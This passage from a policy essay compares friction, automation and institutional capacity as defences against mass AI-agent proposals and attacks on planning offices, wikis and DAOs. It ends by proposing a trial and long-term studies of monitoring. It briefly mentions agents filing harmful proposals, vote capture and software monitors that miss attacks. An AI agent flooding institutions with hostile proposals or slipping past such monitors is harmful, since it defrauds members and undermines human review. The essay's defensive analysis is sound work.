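Finally, people may reject a decision if no person considered their case. Someone who loses a planning dispute may accept the result more readily if an official considered their letter. EU data protection law addresses a similar concern by giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Supporters of automation can answer that an overworked official may spend only a few seconds on a letter, while software at least processes all of it. This is a fair reply if people can appeal to someone with time to consider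 the case properly.

### The case for capacity

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and people who treat today's institutions as fixed.

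Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to ask how trials could become faster without losing their purpose, a question sceptics often leave out. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. They mention resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that these are safer than human drivers.

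They don't discuss captured votes, but their approach suggests remedies other than a higher fee or a better filter. A planning office swamped with applications could stop requiring permits for garden sheds, so that its staff have more time to review factories. Its government could repeal the rule that automatically approves applications the office hasn't decided by the deadline. These reforms would help even if every application came from a person.

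Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For an institution, resilience includes limiting the damage when a safeguard fails. For example, 13,000 unwanted edits do less damage to a wiki that can restore last week's copy in a few minutes, and a DAO can lose less if no single vote can move most of its money.

Capacity also includes people who can respond to an alarm. Harrison reports that the Security Alliance, which helps protect projects in the Ethereum ecosystem, was struggling to raise funds in November 2026 despite the wave of attacks. Better monitoring won't fully make up for a shortage of people to call. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly deny that advanced AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

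Reform is slow. The SEC took 13 years to use its power to shorten one disclosure deadline. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, attackers may have years to exploit the old rules. But an institution that hurries may remove a safeguard without understanding what it was for.

Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, acknowledges the second danger. He is a consultant who advises organisations on such changes, so he stands to gain when they make them. He replies that doing nothing isn't neutral, because AI tools arrive anyway, and that managers should separate the approval steps that serve a purpose from those that survive out of habit. That is sensible advice, but the two may be hard to tell apart in advance, because a two-day wait that would stop an attack can look like a habit if nobody has attacked yet.

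### What would settle the disagreement?

In practice the three positions overlap. At Reserve, software issued an alert, an engineer investigated, and members had enough time to vote. Even Almeida and colleagues accept automated systems that improve accountability. Few people on any side object to software that flags something for a person to review.

The 209 alarms from the monitor described above might occupy one engineer for a few weeks. If agents filed a hundred times as many proposals, harmful and harmless alike, there would be about 20,900 alarms. If people couldn't answer them all, a supporter of friction would charge for each proposal or limit how many could be open, while a supporter of automation would let another program dismiss most of the alarms. Someone who favoured capacity would ask why so many proposals could move money.

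A controlled trial could compare these answers. Researchers could set up mock consultations or DAOs with small treasuries, mix harmful proposals with ordinary ones, and randomly assign each institution a fee with a longer delay, an AI reviewer, or simpler rules with more staff. They would count the harmful proposals that passed, the ordinary ones that failed, and the genuine participants who gave up. The attackers should be able to learn from failure and try again, because a reviewer that catches a fixed set of tricks may miss new ones.

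Records from working institutions would help too. Companies that sell monitoring tend to publicise the attacks they stop, which gives little evidence of how many they miss. A fairer test would follow similar DAOs with and without monitoring for several years and record every hostile proposal, including those that nobody noticed until the money was gone. To assess reform, researchers could measure how long an institution takes to change a rule after someone shows that it is unsafe. If that usually takes years, the institution will need friction or automated defences in the meantime.
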